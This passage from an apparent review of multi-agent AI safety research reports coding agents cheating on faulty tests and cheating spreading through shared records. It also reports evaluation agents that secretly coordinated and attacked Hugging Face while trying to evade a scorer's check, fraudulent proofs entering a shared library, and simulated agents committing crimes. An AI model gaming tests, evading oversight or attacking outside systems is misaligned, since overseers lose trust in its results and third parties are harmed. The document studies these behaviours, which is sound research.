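The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. So even the rate for a single agent depends on a detail that a tester might not think to vary.

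An accepted cheat might act as permission, or it might show agents a method that works. The evidence supports both. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. But rejected cheats also spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 cheated anyway. Warnings from an honest teammate helped much more before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

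Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings kept it at 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

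The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, even though these networks also had a planted cheater. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

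### Why the individual rate does not fix the group rate

A short calculation shows how agents with the same low rate of cheating alone can form very different groups. Suppose an agent cheats with probability *p* if none of its neighbours cheated in the last round, and with probability *q* if at least one did. Each agent has six neighbours, chosen at random. If a share *x* of all agents cheated in the last round, the chance that an agent has at least one cheating neighbour is 1 − (1 − *x*)⁶. The share that cheats in the next round is therefore

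*p* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − (1 − *x*)⁶).

Let *p* be 2%, which is also the rate that a test of a single agent would find. The long-run result depends on *q*, which that test does not measure:

| Chance of cheating after a neighbour cheats (*q*) | Long-run share of agents that cheat |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 44% | 42% |

While cheating is rare, each cheat causes about 6(*q* − *p*) extra cheats in the next round. Cheating therefore spreads if *q* exceeds *p* by more than one sixth, as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person.

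With *q* at 44% and one cheater among 256 agents, the formula gives 3%, 9%, 20% and 33% for the next four rounds. Cheating in Vaid's networks started higher and rose more slowly, from 11% to 30%. It may have started higher partly because agents also respond to honest failures. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing the failed code of six honest teammates, compared with none of those with an empty record. The formula leaves out this effect and the planted honest agents, who never cheat.

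*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a game in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose one of two words and scored points if they matched. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory of its recent rounds. They then wrote an equation for how the share of agents with each memory changes over time.

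In small groups, chance largely determined which word won. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, and the equation predicted which. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. An agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, did not reliably predict the group's choice. Four models had nearly identical first preferences between "her" and "his", but in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his". *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fitted a similar physics-style model to groups of 20 to 500 agents, and found that larger groups were probably at least as likely as smaller ones to settle on an opinion that their members did not initially favour.

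This analysis works because two words and a short memory allow only a limited number of situations. Nobody could list every program that one coding agent might submit to another, let alone measure the second agent's response to each.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and many attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two people from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

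The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. Many of them had impossible tasks, which the evaluation's designers had not intended. Within hours the agents had a way to produce answers that would pass, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so much of the agents' work was an attempt to evade a check that did not exist. To predict this behaviour, someone would have had to foresee the agents' mistaken belief as well as their aims.

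The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. It is less clear whether the group also made its members more willing to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The incident also had no control group, whereas Vaid could compare similar agents that saw different records.

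The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They inferred motives from the written reasoning of the agents they studied, which can leave out the real causes of behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main model involved was an unreleased internal one, so the numbers may not apply to the models that people use. The scale of the attack surprised even specialists, including one of the investigators, who wrote about it in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

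In another case, cheating spread through a group without anyone planting the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, including fraudulent ones, and other agents found the fraudulent proofs when they looked for useful techniques.

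### Simulated societies

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI studied groups over a longer period in *Emergence World* (2026). They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could talk, trade, vote and write to one another. The agents had to earn energy to survive. All five towns had the same roles and the same rules against theft, violence and arson, but different language models ran the agents.

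| Model | Punches, thefts and arson | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes the study as five simulations. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each version "several times" and the general outcome was consistent, but they don't give the number of runs, and the published figures come from one run of each. If a town had a 30% chance of turning out differently, three runs would all have the same outcome more than a third of the time.

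Agents running on Claude committed crimes in the town with a mix of models, though none did in the town where every agent ran on Claude. Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*, concludes that safety is a property of the whole group of agents and their environment, but states that such findings are not presented as causal claims about the models. The Claude agents may have copied the others, retaliated against them or responded to a shortage of energy. Testing these explanations separately would require more towns that differ in only one respect.

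Akkil and colleagues hope that the first days of a run can forecast its outcome, since the towns had clearly diverged within a week. But simple extrapolation can mislead. In the mixed town, crime rose steeply and then levelled off. The researchers suggest this could reflect growing restraint, but according to Emergence AI it happened when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation.

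### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

If nobody can derive what an agent will do, enough observation might seem to be a substitute. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how far this can work under assumptions that favour the observer:

- The agent has an internal model of cause and effect, and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the best result on average.
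- In the setting where the observer watches it, the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision.
- The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has unlimited data on the results of each decision in that setting.

The observer wants to know what the agent will do in a new setting, where something has fixed one feature of the world at a value *z*. In the simplest case, results are either good or bad and the agent has no further information about the situation. The observer can then rule out a decision *d*\* if and only if there is another decision *d* for which

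P(*z* and good, given *d*) + P(*z* and bad, given *d*\*) > 1,

where both probabilities come from the old setting. The condition follows from considering the worst case. Cases that already had the value *z* show what each decision does for them. For all the other cases, the observer does not know what the agent expects to happen once *z* applies. At worst, the agent's model predicts that *d* would fail in all of them and that *d*\* would succeed. If *d* still comes out ahead, the agent will not choose *d*\*.

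Bellot and colleagues give an example of two medical agents that no test in the old setting can tell apart. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure, and the agent must choose between a tablet and an injection. In the new setting, every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The table shows how many of the five types each agent expects to do well:

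| | Tablet | Injection | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old setting, both agents | 2 | 3 | Injection |
| New setting, first agent | 1 | 4 | Injection |
| New setting, second agent | 4 | 2 | Tablet |

Both agents correctly predict the results in the old setting, including how they depend on blood pressure. They disagree only about what would happen if a drug changed the blood pressure of the other three types. In the old setting, both types with good blood pressure do well with the injection, and one of them does badly with the tablet. The sum in the condition is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out the tablet. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and the injection worked for all of them and the tablet for half of them, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the observer could be certain that the agent would choose the injection.

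Tests of single agents are an extreme case. If the new feature is an accepted cheat in a shared record, and no test includes one, both probabilities are zero and the tests cannot rule out anything. This fits Vaid's recommendation that evaluators let agents see the graded work of other agents. Observing an agent in more settings narrows the possibilities, but Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer who knows only that some feature will change, and not how, cannot rule out any decision.

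Prediction is harder if the agent pursues a goal other than the one the observer has in mind, as a reward-seeking model might. Unless the observer knows how closely the two goals are related, past behaviour places no limit on future choices. Prediction is also harder if the agent does not maximise anything consistently, which may be true of language models.

However, the theorem allows for every internal model that fits the data, even contrived ones, and the models of real agents may be much more alike. It also assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Some knowledge of which features of the world influence which others can tighten the limits. Bellot and colleagues argue that this is a reason to design agents with known world models or to find out what models existing agents have learned. An observer who could read the second medical agent's model would know that it would choose the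 tablet.
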